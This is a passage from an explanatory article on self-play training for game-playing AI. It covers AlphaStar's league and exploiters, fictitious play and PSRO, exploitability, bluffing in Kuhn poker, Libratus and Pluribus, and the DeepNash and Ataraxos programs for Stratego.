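| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts, such as marking ladders | 55% |
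| Mixing full and fast searches | 37% |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | 30% |
| Guaranteed visits, with later subtraction | 25% |

Multiplied together, these figures explain about a ninefold saving, well short of fiftyfold. Wu thinks the short test runs underestimate the techniques and that differences in engineering account for some of the rest. KataGo used no human games, but some of its savings came from human knowledge of Go. The savings may not carry over fully to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which calls KataGo its closest practical precedent, cautions that the best split of computation between finishing games and searching positions may differ between Go and chess.

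Volunteers now supply the computing power to train KataGo, whose latest version came out in August 2026. Strong players, including the South Korean national team, train with it, although researchers have found ways to make it lose badly.

Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project based on AlphaZero's method, had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself by June 2025 and was adding about a million a day. By late 2024, most of its networks learned from games stored during earlier self-play runs instead of from a continuous loop of self-play, so the project did not have to generate new games for every network design.

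Leela won the Top Chess Engine Championship, a major contest between chess programs, in 2019 and 2020. Since then it has usually finished second to Stockfish, which in 2020 added a small, fast neural network to its traditional search. In one of the 2025 finals, Stockfish won 35 games, lost 18 and drew 47. Leela came third in 2026. AlphaZero's method is therefore still competitive in chess, but it is not the strongest known way to play.

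### Policy gradients

Tree search would be hard to use in StarCraft II, because a player has far too many possible actions to try and does not see the whole position. AlphaStar therefore learned from the actions it took and what followed, without a search. The basic policy-gradient rule changes the weights w of the policy after each action by

change in w = α · (R − V(s)) · ∇ ln p(a|s)

Here α sets the speed of learning, R is the reward the program went on to receive, and V(s) is the value function's prediction in situation s. The last part is the direction that moves the weights to make the chosen action, a, more probable. The update is the step imitation learning would take to copy the action, multiplied by how much better the result was than expected. If the result was worse than expected, the step goes the other way.

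Suppose a program attacks in a situation with a value of 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of the time if there are no draws. If it wins, the difference R − V(s) is 0.8, and the attack becomes more probable. If it loses, the difference is −1.2, and the attack becomes less probable. An attack that wins 60% of games does as well as expected, so its average push is 0.6 · 0.8 − 0.4 · 1.2 = 0. One that wins 70% gets an average push of +0.2. Without subtracting V(s), the rule would have the same average effect, but its changes to the policy would vary much more from game to game.

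The rule is still noisy because each game gives one result for thousands of actions. In the example with moves A, B and C, the values of A and B correspond to winning about 55% and 70% of games. A program that only had final results would need roughly 75 games with each move to make chance an unlikely explanation for the difference. A search can compare the two moves in a single turn if its value function is accurate. The 2016 version of AlphaGo also used policy gradients to improve its human-trained network, but AlphaGo Zero replaced them with search.

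AlphaStar's training added several corrections to the basic rule. Many programs played games at the same time as the network was learning, so the games came from slightly older versions of the policy. An action that was common in the old policy might be rare in the new one, and its results would then count too much. V-trace corrects for this by multiplying the update by a weight:

weight = min(1, current probability of the action / probability when the program played it)

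If the old policy chose an action 40% of the time and the current one chooses it 10% of the time, that action's result counts for a quarter as much. Limiting this weight to 1 prevents a few actions that have become much more common from dominating the training.

In a game as long as StarCraft, the correction makes it hard to learn how an early action affected later events, because the procedure multiplies the weights of all the actions in between. Ten actions with a weight of 0.5 each reduce the influence of what follows to about a thousandth. Vinyals and colleagues note that with so many possible actions, the old and current policies are very unlikely to match over many steps. They therefore trained the value function without this correction, using temporal-difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon.

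AlphaStar's training also used a new update called UPGO, short for "upgoing policy update", which moves the policy towards sequences of play that went better than average. UPGO uses the real results of the game for as long as the program's actions do at least as well as the value function predicted. When an action does worse, UPGO uses the value function's estimate from that point instead of the real outcome. Suppose AlphaStar builds an expensive factory, uses it well for several minutes, and then loses its army and the game through a careless move. The basic rule would make building the factory less probable because the game ended in a loss. UPGO credits the factory with the good minutes and leaves out the later mistake.

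Vinyals and colleagues tested these additions in a simplified setting, with one map and only Protoss players. A program trained with V-trace alone won 49% of its games on average. Temporal-difference learning raised this to 73%, and UPGO raised it to 82%. During training, the value function received information about the opponent's units as well as the program's own, which made its predictions more accurate. Without the information about the opponent, the win rate fell from 82% to 22%. The policy had no access to the opponent's hidden units, so the finished program had no unfair advantage in real games.

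These tests used fixed opponents, which made the comparison cleaner. In full self-play, the opponents also change, and a program can keep beating its latest opponent while forgetting how to beat earlier ones.

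## Why self-play can go in circles, and how a league of opponents prevents it

Forgetting is a particular risk in the simplest form of self-play, where a program trains only against its own latest version. The program can go in circles without improving, which DeepMind describes as "chasing its tail". This can happen in many ways in StarCraft II. For example, among Protoss units, Stalkers do well against flying Void Rays, Void Rays do well against Immortals (which can't shoot upwards), and Immortals do well against Stalkers.

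### Best responses in rock, paper, scissors

Rock, paper, scissors is small enough to show exactly what goes wrong. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A policy for this game is just three probabilities: r for rock, p for paper and s for scissors. Against an opponent with that policy, the average reward for each move is

rock: s − p

paper: r − s

scissors: p − r

Suppose the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Rock earns −0.1 per game on average, paper earns 0.3 and scissors earns −0.2. The best response to an opponent is the policy that scores highest against it, which here is always playing paper.

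The three moves are non-transitive. Rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, yet rock loses to paper, so a player who always makes the same move is easy to beat. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. The only equilibrium in this game is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. All three rewards above are then zero, and neither player can do better by switching.

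Exploitability is the average reward that a best-responding opponent can win against a policy, beyond the equilibrium result. The equilibrium result here is 0, so the policy with 50% rock has an exploitability of 0.3. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. The equilibrium policy has an exploitability of 0, so no opponent can beat it on average. Other policies can still do better against particular opponents. Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium policy only breaks even on average, while always playing paper would win every game.

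Now suppose a program starts by always playing rock, and in each round of self-play it learns the best response to its latest version.

| Round | New policy | Result against the previous version | Result against the version before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always rock | – | – |
| 1 | Always paper | Wins every game | – |
| 2 | Always scissors | Wins every game | Loses every game |
| 3 | Always rock | Wins every game | Loses every game |
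| 4 | Always paper | Wins every game | Loses every game |

By round 3 the program is back where it started. Designers who looked only at results against the previous version would see a perfect score every round, and a rating computed from those games alone would keep rising.

Self-play can still go in circles when a program changes its policy in small steps, as real programs do. For example, suppose a policy of 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors plays against itself, and each step multiplies the probability of each move by 1 plus that move's average reward. After one step the probabilities are 45%, 39% and 16%. Paper keeps growing and reaches 63% after four steps, then scissors reaches 82% after eight, and rock reaches 78% after twelve. The policy has returned to favouring rock, and its exploitability has risen from 0.3 to 0.57. Smaller steps slow this drift away from the equilibrium but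 don't reverse it.

### Training against the average of past opponents

In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed a method now called fictitious play. In each round, the player finds the best response to the average of all the opponent's past policies instead of only the latest one. The table shows a program doing this against its own past policies, again starting with rock. When two moves are equally good, it takes the one it has played less often.

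| Round | New policy | Rock, paper and scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 0.17 |
| 7 | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | 0.14 |
| 8 | Rock | 3, 2, 3 | 0.13 |
| 9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 0.11 |

In round 3, naive self-play would switch to scissors, but this program still counts the earlier rock, so it plays paper again. After n rounds, the exploitability of its average policy is 1/n. After 100 rounds, the program has played rock 34 times and the other two moves 33 times each, so its average policy is very close to the equilibrium.

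Only the average of the policies converges. Each new policy is still a single move, so an opponent who knows it can win every game. To benefit from the method, a player has to choose one of the past policies at random before each game, or train a new policy to copy the average.

Vinyals and colleagues note that the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Convergence is not guaranteed in general for games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum. The guarantee also assumes that the player finds an exact best response in every round and gives every past policy equal weight. Finding a best response in rock, paper, scissors takes one line of arithmetic, but in StarCraft II even an approximate one would take a long run of reinforcement learning.

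Learning programs therefore use a looser version, called fictitious self-play. The designers save copies of the program during training, and the program plays against copies chosen at random. According to Zhang and colleagues, AlphaGo's policy network trained this way in 2016. They also describe a compromise in OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions, choosing the stronger ones more often.

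### Policy-space response oracles

Giving every past policy equal weight can waste a lot of time. Suppose the collection holds 90 copies that always play rock and one newer copy that always plays paper. The best response to the average is paper again, and scissors becomes the better choice only when the collection holds about 180 copies of paper.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017, chooses the weights more carefully. It first plays the saved policies against one another and records the results in a table. It then treats the table as a small game in which each player picks one of the saved policies, and computes that game's Nash equilibrium, which gives the weights. The program learns a best response to this mixture, the new policy joins the collection, and the process repeats. With 90 copies of rock and one of paper, the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper, since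 paper beats everything else in the collection, so the next policy is scissors.

Zhang and colleagues work through this for rock, paper, scissors using double oracle, an older method that PSRO extends. Starting from rock, double oracle adds paper and then scissors. The equilibrium of the small game is now to play each a third of the time. This is also the equilibrium of the full game, so no further policy can improve on it. Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies if each best response is exact.

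PSRO handles large games by using reinforcement learning instead of computing an exact best response. Each round takes a lot of computation, because a new policy may have to relearn basic skills before it can compete with increasingly strong opponents. If the designers cut its training short, they add a poor response to the collection. The table of results also grows with the square of the number of policies. Some researchers instead change the learning rule so that self-play itself stops cycling between strategies, as DeepMind did for the board game Stratego.

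### Where real games are most circular

AlphaZero became very strong in chess, shogi and Go by playing only its latest version. Plain self-play would rarely make progress if every large game were as circular as rock, paper, scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. It argues that in games people enjoy, strategies are most non-transitive at middling levels of skill. The worst strategies lose to nearly everything and the best beat nearly everything, so there is little room for circles at either end. In between, many styles are about equally good overall, but each does well against some of the others and badly against the rest. If height stands for skill and width for the number of such styles, the game has the shape of a spinning top.

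Go provably contains enormous cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof uses strategies that begin by placing stones in a pattern that identifies them. Each strategy reads the other's pattern and looks up in a shared list which of the two should win, and the other one resigns. The list can contain any arrangement of winners and losers, including one huge cycle. Each player can use half the board for its pattern, which is enough for a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody plays Go like this, so the proof does not show that a learning program would run into these cycles.

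To see where the cycles lie, the researchers generated about 1,000 players for each of several small games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The players were search programs that differed in how many moves they looked ahead and in their random choices, and some tried to lose. The researchers recorded the results of all the pairings, computed a Nash equilibrium, and grouped the players that had any weight in it. They then removed this group, computed a new equilibrium among the remaining players, and repeated this until no players were left. The early groups contained the strongest players, and a large group indicated a need for many different styles at that level. The groups were small among the strongest and weakest players and largest in the middle.

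Czarnecki and colleagues also tested how many opponents a learner needs. They started with a set of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest one with a player that beat the set on average. To make the test hard, they always chose the weakest player that qualified. Small sets went in circles, but sets above a certain size, which depended on the game, reached the best players in almost all experiments.

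The account does not fit every game. In Blotto, where two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the groups keep growing as skill rises, because a strong player has to switch unpredictably among many arrangements. A simplified form of poker showed a similar pattern. The evidence from board games also comes from tiny boards, where a deep search plays almost perfectly, which may contribute to the narrowing at high skill. The researchers also included StarCraft II, using about 900 players from AlphaStar's training, but they cautioned that those data reflect how DeepMind trained the players more than the game as a whole.

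If the account is right, a program that starts at a high level needs fewer kinds of opponents. Search may lift AlphaZero above the widest part of the spinning top even early in training, and copying people does something similar for AlphaStar. The account fits what the projects did, since AlphaStar had no search and used a much more complicated set of opponents than AlphaZero. This comparison does not test the account directly, because nobody knows how wide the top is for full-size Go or StarCraft II.

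### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong StarCraft II programs. A program tends to concentrate on the strategies that are easier to improve. For example, if it still uses flying units badly, it loses games with them and soon stops building them. Its saved copies then no longer build them either, so it gets no practice against a strategy that a human opponent might use.

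A player who wants to improve might ask friends to use particular strategies against them, even ones that would fail against most people. DeepMind's league applied this idea with main agents, which learned to beat every opponent, and exploiters, which learned to find weaknesses. All started from the policy trained to copy human games. During training, frozen copies of the agents joined the league and remained there as opponents.

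Twelve programs learned at the same time over 44 days. Each of the three StarCraft II races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. By the end, the league held almost 900 frozen players.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number learning | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | Each other, themselves and the whole league | Main agents only | All frozen players |
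| When a copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After winning over 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | After winning over 70% of games against every player in the league, or after 2 billion steps |
| Return to the human-trained policy | Never | Whenever a copy joins | 25% of the time when a copy joins |

A main agent played 35% of its games against the latest main agents, as self-play. It played another 50% against frozen players from the whole league, more often against those that were hard for it to beat. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and against earlier main agents that it had once beaten but now lost to. If there were no such opponents, it used these games for more self-play.

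Main exploiters looked for flaws in the current main agents. An exploiter that kept losing would have learned little, so when its win rate was below 20% it also practised against older copies of the main agents. League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could handle. Even an unsound strategy, such as an early attack that any prepared opponent could stop, was useful if it beat the main agent, because the main agent then had to learn to stop it.

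Resetting the exploiters to the human-trained policy made them more varied. Without a reset, an exploiter might have kept refining the same trick instead of finding a different weakness. Han and colleagues at Tencent, who built TStarBot-X, worked out from the published figures that main exploiters were reset about once a day and league exploiters about every two days. The main agents were never reset, so they kept what they had learned.

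### Choosing the hardest opponents

The league held hundreds of frozen players, and a main agent soon won almost every game against many of them. Drawing opponents with equal chances would have wasted most of its training. Vinyals and colleagues therefore introduced prioritized fictitious self-play, which draws an opponent B with probability

chance of playing B = f(x) / (sum of f over all candidates)

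Here x is the learner's win rate against an opponent, and f turns it into a weight. For the main agents, the usual choice was

f(x) = (1 − x)^k

The exponent k controls how strongly the method favors hard opponents. An opponent the learner always beats gets no games. Suppose a main agent wins 90% of its games against opponent A, 50% against B and 20% against C. With k = 2, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. They add up to 0.90, so the agent plays 1% of these games against A, 28% against B and 71% against C.

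| Opponent | Learner's win rate | Equal chances | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| B | 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| C | 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The last column shows a second choice of f, which favors opponents close to the learner's own level. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used it when practicing against older copies. If the learner nearly always loses to C, it learns more from games against B.

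Favoring hard opponents also changes the learner's objective. A program that always beats nine opponents and always loses to a tenth wins 90% of its games if it faces each equally often. Training then gives it only a weak incentive to fix the weakness, yet anyone who discovers the tenth opponent's strategy can beat it every time. Under the formula, the program would play all its games against the tenth opponent until it began to win some of them.

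### What each part of the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each part in the simplified Protoss-only setting they had used to test UPGO, with much shorter training than the full league. They rated the resulting main agents against a fixed set of test opponents. On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0 and the game's built-in Elite opponent is rated 603.

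| Opponents during training | Elo of the main agent |
|---|---|
| All past versions, with equal chances | 1,143 |
| Past versions, with hard ones more often | 1,273 |
| Latest version only | 1,519 |
| Half latest version, half hard past versions | 1,540 |
| The same, plus main exploiters | 1,693 |
| The same, plus main and league exploiters | 1,824 |

Plain self-play did far better than fictitious self-play, even though only fictitious play has a convergence guarantee. That guarantee doesn't cover speed, and in a short training run a learner benefits from playing its strongest available opponent. Adding hard past versions to self-play raised the rating by only 21 points, but it also reduced forgetting. The program's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions was higher with this mixture than with plain self-play. An average rating can hide weakness against particular opponents,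 because a program can offset a few bad matchups with good results against others.

The exploiters added 284 points in total, a much larger effect than the choice between self-play and the mixture. This figure may somewhat overstate the league's benefit, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from AlphaStar's full training run, and a program that had trained against league exploiters may have been better prepared for the test. Exploiters also need their own computing power, which the designers could have used for something else.

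Vinyals and colleagues looked for cycles in the full league by counting trios of players in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in at least 70% of games. They found about 3 million cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only around 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters and their copies made up most of the league, so they would be expected to appear in more cycles, but this can't explain the whole difference. If the league had 900 players, about 260 of them main agents, roughly one in 40 trios with an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with about one in 14,000 trios of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, as they should if training is making real progress.

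Two other results support this. The main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which suggests that weaknesses in the main agents were getting harder to find. The researchers also kept 17 strategies out of the league for testing, such as an early attack with defensive cannons, and the main agents improved against these too. They probably would not have improved if they had only learned to counter the exploiters in their league.

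### What smaller teams found

AlphaStar trained on 3,072 TPU cores and ran 192,000 StarCraft II matches at once. Han and colleagues used 288 graphics processors, ran 6,300 matches at once, and trained only a Zerg player on a single map. They estimated that AlphaStar's learners processed data about 50 times faster in total than theirs.

Han and colleagues first tried to copy AlphaStar's league. Their version had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but within five days nearly all the players in the league were building the same few units, mostly Zerglings, Roaches, Banelings, Queens and Ravagers. An earlier attempt with a different network ended in much the same way after 20 days.

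One cause was that the exploiters were reset before they could catch up with the main agent. With less computing power, an exploiter would have needed more than ten days to complete as many steps as one of AlphaStar's exploiters did between resets. The researchers shortened this period, which left the exploiters too little time to become a serious threat to the main agent. The gap widened as the main agent improved. AlphaStar's strategy summary, z, which was supposed to keep the play varied, also had less and less effect on the main agent.

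Limited computing power may not be the only explanation, because games between two Zerg players offer fewer workable strategies than games between different races. Han and colleagues examined AlphaStar's games against people and found that it used only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens in matches between two Zerg players. Training all three races together may have given DeepMind's league much of its variety.

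The Tencent team's solution was to give the exploiters a better start. They trained six versions of the human-copying policy, each on games that featured a particular unit or plan, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. Some exploiters began from these specialized policies. Others continued from an earlier exploiter instead of returning to the human-trained policy. One type always started from the most successful earlier exploiter. Another started from one that won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent, because it was strong enough to be useful but had room to improve.

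With the same computing power, this league used a much wider range of units than the copy of AlphaStar's league. After about 25 days of training, the main agent won all five of its games against a player in Master, StarCraft II's second-highest rank. After 33 days, it beat another Master player 4–1. These matches don't show how much the new exploiters contributed, because no agent from the copied league played the same people. The team had also written rules for a few critical situations, such as which building to prepare when the opponent seems about to use flying units.

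Han and colleagues at Tencent left out league exploiters. They suspected that extra games against the main agent's past versions would help about as much, but they did not test this, and DeepMind's ratings are evidence against it.

They also saw a strong exploiter distort a main agent. For a time, their main agent built defenses against air attack whenever its opponent blocked the entrance to its base, even if it had seen no sign of flying units. One exploiter in the league had been winning by blocking its entrance and then quickly building Mutalisks, which fly. This reaction made sense against that exploiter, but it would have wasted resources against most people.

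*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) proposes a different way to make exploiters more useful. Each exploiter is goal-conditioned, meaning it receives a goal as an extra input and learns to pursue it. Goals can direct the search for weaknesses towards different parts of the game, whereas an exploiter without a goal has to find a weakness by chance while trying to win. The paper reports that these exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the league. The programs also learned to model their opponents so they could respond to a strategy as it unfolded. The resulting program was stronger than AlphaStar and used orders of magnitude less computing power, but the comparison covers only Protoss-versus-Protoss games and counts the computing power used by a single learner rather than the whole league.

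### How exploitable the programs remain

Nobody can compute the exact exploitability of a program in a game as large as StarCraft II, but researchers can estimate it by freezing the program and training a new opponent to beat it. If the opponent succeeds, the program is exploitable. If it fails, a better opponent might still succeed, so the estimate may be too low.

Ding used this test to compare several training methods in the fighting game Street Fighter II. Both players controlled the same character, and separate programs learned to play on the left and right sides of the screen. All the methods in the table started from a policy that had learned to fight the game's built-in computer opponent.

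| Method | Training steps in millions (left / right) | Best Elo (left / right) | Win rate of a new exploiter (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest opponent only | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The league produced the strongest left-side player by a wide margin. On the right, PSRO did slightly better than the league with about a quarter of the training. The methods differed much less in exploitability. A new exploiter learned to win at least 88% of its games against every method's players, whereas it should win only about half against an equilibrium policy. Although the league's players had much higher ratings, they were not clearly harder to exploit than those trained against only the latest opponent.

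These results show that a program can have a high rating within a pool of programs and still have serious weaknesses. Human players found some of these without any training software, and could beat the programs fairly consistently by staying in a defensive position and using well-timed low kicks. Ding trained the programs on a single server, so the results don't show how exploitable a league on AlphaStar's scale would be.

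## Hidden information and the need to be unpredictable

In rock, paper, scissors, opponents can exploit a predictable player because both sides choose at once. Hidden cards or pieces also make predictability a weakness in games where players take turns. A chess player who has found the best move could announce it in advance and lose nothing. But a poker player who bets only with strong cards reveals them with every bet, and opponents soon learn to fold. To profit from strong cards, the player must sometimes make the same bet with weak ones.

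Brown and Sandholm (2017) write that "the value of an action depends on the probability it is played". A good player therefore needs a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with suitable probabilities.

### A small bluffing game

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn described a version of poker small enough to solve by hand. The deck holds only a jack, a queen and a king. Anna and Ben each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. Anna acts first and can bet another chip or check, which means passing without a bet. If she bets, Ben can call by adding a chip of his own, or fold and give up the pot. If she checks, Ben can also check, or he can bet, and Anna must then call or fold. Unless someone folds, the higher card wins.

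Suppose Anna always bets with the king and never with the queen. She still has to decide how often to bet with the jack, as a bluff. Ben's only hard decision after a bet comes when he holds the queen, which beats a jack and loses to a king. Folding costs him one chip. Calling wins two chips if Anna is bluffing and loses two if she isn't. If she bluffs with one jack in three, 75% of the bets he faces with a queen come from a king, and calling earns him on average

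0.25 · 2 − 0.75 · 2 = −1

This is exactly what he gets by folding, so he has no way to take advantage of her.

| How often Anna bets with a jack | Ben's best reply with a queen | Average result of one bluff | Anna's average result per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | −0.5 | −0.11 |
| One time in three | Either | −1 | −0.06 |
| Always | Call | −2 | −0.28 |

The last column assumes that Ben plays his best reply and that Anna plays her queens correctly. Anna always loses one chip when she checks with a jack. Bluffing with the jack is half a chip better than checking if Ben never expects a bluff, and a full chip worse if he always expects one.

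Ben also has to mix calls and folds. In the middle row, he calls with one queen in three, which makes a bluff worth as much to Anna as a check. If he called less often, she could profit by bluffing with every jack, and if he called more often, she could do better by never bluffing.

Anna has other equally good strategies. In the equilibria that *AlphaExploitem* (2026) lists, she can bet with the jack at any rate up to one third, as long as she bets with the king three times as often. At rates below one third, she checks with some of her kings to trap Ben. She loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand in each equilibrium because she has to act first, so equal players break even if they take turns going first. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) notes that every equilibrium includes some random choices.

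The three-to-one ratio makes such games hard for a program, because the right way to play a jack depends on what Anna would have done with a king. A program can't find the answer by studying her actual hand alone.

### How poker programs coped

This dependence breaks the kind of search AlphaZero uses. Brown and Sandholm (2019) give the example of rock, paper, scissors in which one player chooses in secret before the other does. If the first player's search assumes that the opponent will choose each move a third of the time, all three moves have a value of zero, so the search might choose rock every time. An opponent who noticed this would switch to paper, and rock would then be worth −1.

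Strong poker programs instead learn from self-play with a method called counterfactual regret minimization. After a simulated hand, the program works out what its other actions would have earned. It can do this because it has access to both players' policies. For each action a, it keeps a running total called the regret, which changes by

change in regret(a) = value of a − average value of the current policy

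Actions with higher regret become more probable. If a program bets half the time and checks half the time in some situation, and betting would earn 2 chips and checking 0, it earns 1 chip on average. The regret for betting rises by 1 and the regret for checking falls by 1, so the program bets more often next time. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of all the policies approaches a Nash equilibrium, as it does in fictitious play.

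Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus used this method for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. That game has about 10^161 decision points, so Libratus first solved a simplified version. The simplified version treated bets of similar size as equal and sorted the 2.4 billion possible hands in the last betting round into 1.25 million groups. Solving it produced a strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, that was detailed for the early rounds and rough for the later ones.

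From the third of the four betting rounds onward, Libratus computed a more detailed strategy during play. Earlier programs had done this too, but they assumed that the opponent was following the blueprint, so an opponent could exploit them by playing differently. Libratus instead used the blueprint to estimate the value of each hand the opponent might hold. When it solved the rest of the game, it gave an imagined opponent the choice of taking that amount or playing on. This kept the new strategy from leaving the real opponent much better off with any hand than the blueprint would have. A third component used the bets opponents actually made to fill in missing parts of the blueprint.

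In January 2017 Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*. A big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes.

Pluribus, a later program by the same researchers, played six-player Texas hold'em. It couldn't search to the end of every hand, so it needed another way to avoid becoming predictable, like a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors. Where its search stopped, it let every player choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint strategy and three versions of it that folded, called and raised more often, respectively. A predictable strategy would lose to at least one of these, so the search favored balanced play.

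Pluribus learned its blueprint in eight days on one 64-core server, for about $144. Carnegie Mellon University reported that it then beat 13 professionals, five at a time, over 10,000 hands. The method is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with six players, so these results are the evidence that it works.

### Why Stratego is harder

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of a 10×10 board. The players then take turns moving one piece and try to capture the opponent's Flag. Each player can see where the enemy pieces are but not which pieces they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the lower-ranked piece usually leaves the board. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the Marshal, the strongest, if it attacks first. Bombs can't move, and only a Miner can remove them.

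A Texas hold'em player has 1,326 possible hands, so a program can estimate a value for each. A Stratego player can arrange the pieces in about 1.4 × 10^33 ways. A computer listing a billion per second would need about three million times the age of the universe to list them all. The often-quoted figure of 10^66 counts the combinations of both players' arrangements.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the poker methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. Gabriele Farina, the project's senior researcher, said that poker techniques "definitely could not scale in this setting" (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*). Stratego games also last for hundreds of moves and don't break up into short stages as poker hands do.

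### DeepNash

DeepMind's program DeepNash, introduced in 2022, avoided the problem by not searching. Google DeepMind (2022) said that game-tree search did not scale well enough for Stratego. DeepNash learned a policy from scratch through self-play and used it directly to choose moves.

Without search, it still had to avoid going in circles. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with regularization, which here means a penalty for straying too far from a reference policy. For the program's own actions, the training reward is

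reward − η · ln(probability of the action / its probability in the reference policy)

The constant η sets the strength of the penalty. At DeepMind's example value of 0.2, taking an action that is twice as probable as in the reference policy reduces the player's reward by about 0.14. The player also receives the opponent's penalty as a bonus, which keeps the game zero-sum. Learning in this modified game settles on a single pair of policies, which is not an equilibrium of the real game. That pair becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

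In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. The table starts with a reference policy that almost always shows heads. The first round is DeepMind's example, and the later rounds follow from the same formula.

| Round | Heads, player who wants a match | Heads, player who wants a mismatch |
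|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 26% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |

In Stratego, this training taught DeepNash to vary its play. It could produce billions of different starting arrangements, and it occasionally left its Flag without Bombs around it, which experts consider a useful surprise. It also learned to bluff. In one game, it chased an enemy rank-8 piece with an unrevealed Scout, a rank-2 piece, as if the Scout were the Marshal. The opponent sent its Spy to capture the supposed Marshal and lost the Spy.

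DeepNash also learned the value of hidden information. In another game, it had lost two strong pieces, but none of its remaining pieces had been exposed, while the opponent had revealed most of their best ones. Its value function estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won.

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older Stratego programs. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked games against people on the website Gravon and won 42, or 84%. This put it third in both the site's 2022 ranking and its all-time ranking.

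Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, argue that this result overstates DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and the final 2022 ranking listed only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. DeepNash was clearly a strong player, but not better than the best people. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

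### How Ataraxos learned

Ataraxos, the program Sokota and colleagues built, also began with random play and used no human games. One network arranges the pieces, and another moves them. The setup network fills the squares one at a time, choosing each piece based on those it has already placed. Its setups are the starting positions for the games, and both networks learn from the results.

Good moves depend on what the opponent's setup is likely to be. When the researchers replaced the setup network with random arrangements in a test run, the program improved much less. Random setups are weak, and training on them also led the move network to predict the wrong pieces.

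Ataraxos learned to choose moves using policy gradients, the type of method AlphaStar used. Researchers had long assumed that algorithms based on game theory would clearly beat policy gradients in games with hidden information, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*. Ataraxos weakens that assumption, although it uses an idea from game theory to control its updates. Its training limits how far the policy can change at once and pulls it towards random play, which means picking a movable piece at random and then a random move for that piece.

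The earlier rock, paper, scissors example shows why these two parts must work together. Eight steps of self-play changed a policy from 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors to 82% scissors. Suppose the program also raises the three probabilities to the power 2/3 after each step and rescales them to add up to 100%, which pulls them towards one another. After eight steps, the policy is 33% rock, 32% paper and 35% scissors, close to the equilibrium.

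If the steps are a tenth as large, a pull about a tenth as strong is enough to prevent the drift. A program can therefore learn quickly at first with large steps and a strong pull. It has to weaken the pull eventually, because a policy that stays close to random play makes many bad moves, and it must shrink the steps at the same time.

Ataraxos followed this plan over about 42,000 rounds of training. The strength of the pull on the move network fell from 0.05 to about 0.002. The learning rate, which controls the step size, stayed at its maximum for about 2,300 rounds and then fell to a twentieth of that. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the pull too slowly left the program underdeveloped. When they weakened it too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable, often became easy to exploit, and had trouble learning more.

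DeepNash and Ataraxos both used regularization to stop the circling. DeepNash kept its penalty constant and repeatedly updated the reference policy, while Ataraxos kept random play as the reference and weakened the penalty.

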